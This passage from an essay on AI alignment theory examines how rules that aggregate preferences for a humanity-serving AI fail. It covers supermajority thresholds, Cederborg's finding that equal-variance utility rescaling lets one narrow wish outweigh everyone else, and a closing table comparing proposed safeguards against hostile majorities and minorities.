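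Requiring a larger majority would help only up to a point. If an option needed 90% of the votes, a 51% majority could no longer impose it. But a united 90% could still do anything to the remaining 10%, and any group of more than 10% could block every option.

Adding up utilities lets strong feelings outweigh weak ones, so 49% who dread persecution should prevail over 51% who would slightly enjoy persecuting them. But the designers must first put everyone's utilities on the same scale. One published method rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread around their average. Cederborg shows that this gives enormous power to anyone with a sufficiently narrow wish.

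Suppose an ordinary person considers half of the available options good and the other half bad. After rescaling, the gap between good and bad is 2 points. Suppose someone else wants exactly one option out of $N$ and considers the others equally worthless. His utilities hardly vary, so the method stretches them a great deal, and the gap between his favourite and the rest becomes about $\sqrt{N}$ points.

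If eight billion ordinary people all oppose his favourite, they lose 16 billion points in total when he gets it. He wins if $\sqrt{N}$ is larger than that, which takes about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ options. Far more AIs than that could be built. In one of Cederborg's examples, each design gives every person's delegate somewhere between zero and $10^{20}$ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates produces about $10^{40}$ designs, and the man with the narrow wish then outweighs the rest of humanity by a factor of more than six billion.

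The method works the same way whatever he wants, so he wins whether or not he is hostile, even if his favourite outcome is the worst possible one for everyone else. Two related ways of rescaling have the same flaw. It causes little trouble for a person weighing up moral theories, because they are usually choosing between a handful of actions.

As in Harsanyi's reply to Hare, a large enough majority can also still outvote the people it persecutes.

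The table compares these changes, assuming that the AI predicts people's preferences correctly.

| Change | Hostile minority stopped? | Hostile majority stopped? | Judgement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the deal only | No, if it could do harm in the fallback | No, if it could do harm in the fallback | Which preferences are hostile |
| Filter the deal and the fallback | Yes, if the filter recognises the hostility | Yes, if the filter recognises the hostility | Which preferences are hostile, including those stated as principles |
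| Cederborg's rule | Yes, if the victims have a veto | Yes, but a well-meaning majority may still interfere | Which preferences are about a person, and what counts as concern |
| Contributor check and fallback CEV | Probably, if the contributors' own vote is safe | Yes, if the contributors would object | How much each person contributed, and who would ignore others if unchecked |
| Pareto improvements only | It can't inflict harm, but it can demand more or block everything | Yes | What to compare each option with |
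| Pareto improvements by filtered preferences | Mostly, but any absolute conviction can block everything | Yes | What to compare with, and which preferences to ignore |
| Drop the lottery | Yes | No | Very little |
| Add up utilities with equal variance | No, if its wishes are narrow enough | Only if there are enough victims | Which options to include when rescaling |
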